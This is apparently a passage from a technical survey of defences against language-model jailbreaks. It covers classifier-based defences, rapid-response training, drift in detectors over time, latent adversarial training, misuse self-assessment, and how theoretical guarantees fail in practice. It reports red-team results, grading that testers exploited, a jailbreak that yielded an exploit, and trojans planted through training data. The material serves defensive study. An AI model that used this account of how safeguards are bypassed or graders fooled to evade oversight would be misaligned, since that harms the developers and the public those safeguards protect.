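Deciding whether an attack has succeeded takes judgement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Anthropic in which paid testers tried to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Graders compared each answer with an unguarded model's. Of 113 reports, nine counted as answering more than six questions if half the unguarded model's detail was enough, but none counted as answering more than five if full detail was required. The testers who submitted the highest-scoring reports mostly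 exploited the grading instead of getting past the defence.

The grader is usually another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that many of these graders count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the grader does can also get a near-perfect score, because both miss the same attacks.

Companies and attackers also disagree about whether real cases count as jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after the model's launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by July Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks.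 Their draft includes a standard definition of a "universal" jailbreak, roughly one that works on most harmful questions in a subject.

### What the defender gets to see

Defences against jailbreaks assume different kinds of access, and each has a rough counterpart in the theory.

| What the defender has | Typical defence | Closest formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that testers or programs produce before release | Train a classifier to block them | Imperfect attacker, train-then-ship |
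| Attacks observed after release | Update the classifier each time | Live attacker |
| The model's internal activations and a list of harmful answers | Train against perturbed activations | Prior knowledge of a larger set |
| Harmless prompts and plain harmful requests | Flag prompts that the model processes unusually | Clean data only |

A defender with only clean data can't tell worlds A and B apart in the two-world example, so such a defender has to rely on real jailbreaks having something in common. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) looks for this common feature in the outputs of the model's intermediate layers. Its detector is designed for a defender who has no jailbreak samples and doesn't know the type of attack. The tests use equal numbers of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, but most real prompts are harmless, so false alarms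 matter much more in practice than in the tests.

### Training on attacks from testers

Constitutional Classifiers, the defence that Sharma and colleagues tested, consists of two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off. To create their training data, a language model generates examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Programs then rewrite these examples in many ways and add new attacks based on known jailbreak techniques. As in the train-then-ship model, the classifiers learn from attack programs that may not cover every attack.

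For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues built 5,681 attempts from techniques and rewriting methods that had not been used to rewrite the training examples. The guarded model blocked 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This result goes further than the formal guarantee, which covers only the attacker used in training. However, the researchers had set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in a larger dataset that included these 5,681, so the test was not completely independent. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

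The paid testers, about 183 of whom were active, had spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too cautious for real use.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the refusal rate to 0.05%. Their system first applies a linear probe, which is a linear predictor on the model's internal activations, and sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. They tested probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. Because the data was split by tester rather than by technique, a held-out tester may have used a method that also appeared in the training data.

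New testers then made about 198,000 attempts on the complete system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The difference is only modest evidence of progress, because if the new system had been exactly as vulnerable as the old one, and the attempts were independent, 198,000 attempts would have produced at most one such attack about 12% of the time. Expert attackers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and much effort, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that had survived the paid testers.

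Researchers can also hold out subjects instead of techniques. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) presents a defence for models that accept both images and text. The defence uses a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes jailbreaks from refusals. Versions fitted to 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals from one category of harm were tested on four other categories. Average attack success on those categories was within 1.8 percentage points of the main version's. This is evidence that the defence works on new subjects, but it provides little evidence about new techniques.

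### Updating after each observed attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed to block whole groups of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They chose six attack strategies and created a changed version of each for testing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Observe one successful attack for each strategy.
2. Have a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at different harmful requests.
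3. Train a classifier that reads prompts on the imitations and on harmless prompts.
4. Set its threshold so that it refuses as many prompts as before.

Averaged over three models, this reduced the success rate of attacks by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the changed versions. An attack that used to work half the time would then work 0.2% or 3.2% of the time, respectively. The average success rate over both kinds of test was about 1.3% with the imitations and 12% without them. The harmful requests in the test attacks differed from those in training, but every test attack belonged to a strategy that the defender had already seen. The experiment therefore shows how much one correction can achieve within a strategy, but not how many strategies there are.

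Splitting the data by date comes closer to the live-attacker model. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At a threshold where 0.1% of harmless prompts caused a false alarm, this fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while a version retrained every week caught 99.7%.

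The retrained detector did equally well whether people labelled the new prompts or it used its own predictions as labels. Piet and colleagues say that self-labelling fails on completely new attacks, so it can replace true labels only while new attacks resemble old ones. Their data are also skewed towards slow change, because about 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 templates on one website, weighted by the templates' popularity, and many later prompts therefore reuse earlier templates. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't try to evade the detector.

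They therefore added a monitor that looks for prompts that reliably produce harmful answers, whatever their wording. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. However, the monitor caught some new types of attack that the detector missed.

Claude Fable 5 went through such an update in June 2026. According to Poireault, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. It returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure, like the 99.6% in Peng and colleagues' experiment, measures protection against a known attack. The new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

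When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model answers instead, which resembles abstention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Fable 5.1, reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, although the classifiers still blocked some harmless uses. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. This doesn't certify that none exists, as a perfect attack oracle's answer would, and it depends on how Anthropic defines "critical".

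### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training tries to cover attacks that nobody has listed. A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, the activations. If f denotes the early layers and g the later ones, the network computes g(f(x)). Training then minimizes, over the network's weights, the average of

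max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where L is the loss and δ is a change to the activations. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker would change x instead. For text this requires a search over discrete words, whereas activations can change gradually, so projected gradient descent works on them directly.

The perturbation set is again a norm ball, this time around the activations. Every change to a prompt has some effect on the activations, so a large enough ball would include the effects of jailbreaks, along with many changes that no prompt can produce. But nobody knows how large the ball must be. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) say in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret and hard to choose in a principled way.

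An image classifier was tested on 18 attacks from the benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues, none of which had been used in training. Latent training improved the area under the curve of clean against robust accuracy by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For a text classifier facing attacks written by people, the advantage was only 1.1%. The experiments did not include jailbreaks. In some experiments with language models, training even strengthened trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted through the training data.

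*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence against jailbreaks. The method searches for a change to the model's activations that pushes it towards a particular harmful answer, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The training used no written jailbreaks, so all five attack methods in the table were new to the model, Llama 3 8B. The last row also includes training against changes to the model's numerical representation of words.

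| Training | Average success of five attacks (%) | Success of the strongest attack (%) | General knowledge test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.8 | 48.8 | 63.8 |
| Practice in refusing | 7.2 | 14.3 | 63.9 |
| Practice in refusing, with perturbed activations | 2.2 | 6.8 | 61.3 |

The true success rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false positives. But they still found jailbreaks by hand.

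This method needs a list of harmful answers to push the model towards, though not a list of attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026) identifies the narrow range of behaviours in such training as a basic limitation. It proposes a version without target answers and reports better resistance to jailbreaks without excessive refusals.

### Which assumptions of the theorems fail

In the live-attacker model, the learner finds out the true label after every prediction, but a company that runs a language model often never learns whether an answer helped someone cause harm. Peng and colleagues assume that someone can detect harmful answers afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for them. After each response, Claude gives a short assessment of the conversation's safety. With Fable 5, these assessments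 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations are harmful. At these rates, the system would flag 78 of them along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Someone would have to sort the flagged conversations before the developer had reliable labels. The comparison also leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

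The theorem also assumes that the defender notices every successful attack. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so this assumption fails in practice. The defender makes no correction after an attack it doesn't notice, so the limit of lit successful attacks no longer holds.

Montasser and colleagues assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. When the distribution changes, a predictor's error rate can grow, as the fixed detector's did in 2023. Such a change undermines the guarantees for a predictor that stays fixed after release, but not the mistake bound for a live attacker, which requires only that one hypothesis labels every input correctly.

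For some requests, however, such a hypothesis may not exist. A request for help with a software flaw may be acceptable from a security team and dangerous from a criminal, but a classifier that sees only the text has to treat both alike. Anthropic offers vetted users Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.

The last assumption is a finite Littlestone dimension. Even the linear probe of Cunningham and colleagues is a halfspace, and the class of halfspaces over the real numbers has infinite Littlestone dimension. Limited precision makes the dimension finite, but the resulting bound is too large to be useful. One of their example probes has 46 × 4,096 = 188,416 weights. With 16 bits per weight, there are at most 2^3,014,656 different probes, so the standard bound for finite classes allows about three million successful attacks. A wide margin between harmful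 and harmless activations would give a much lower limit, as in the Perceptron bound, but an attacker who can write any text has no reason to preserve that margin.
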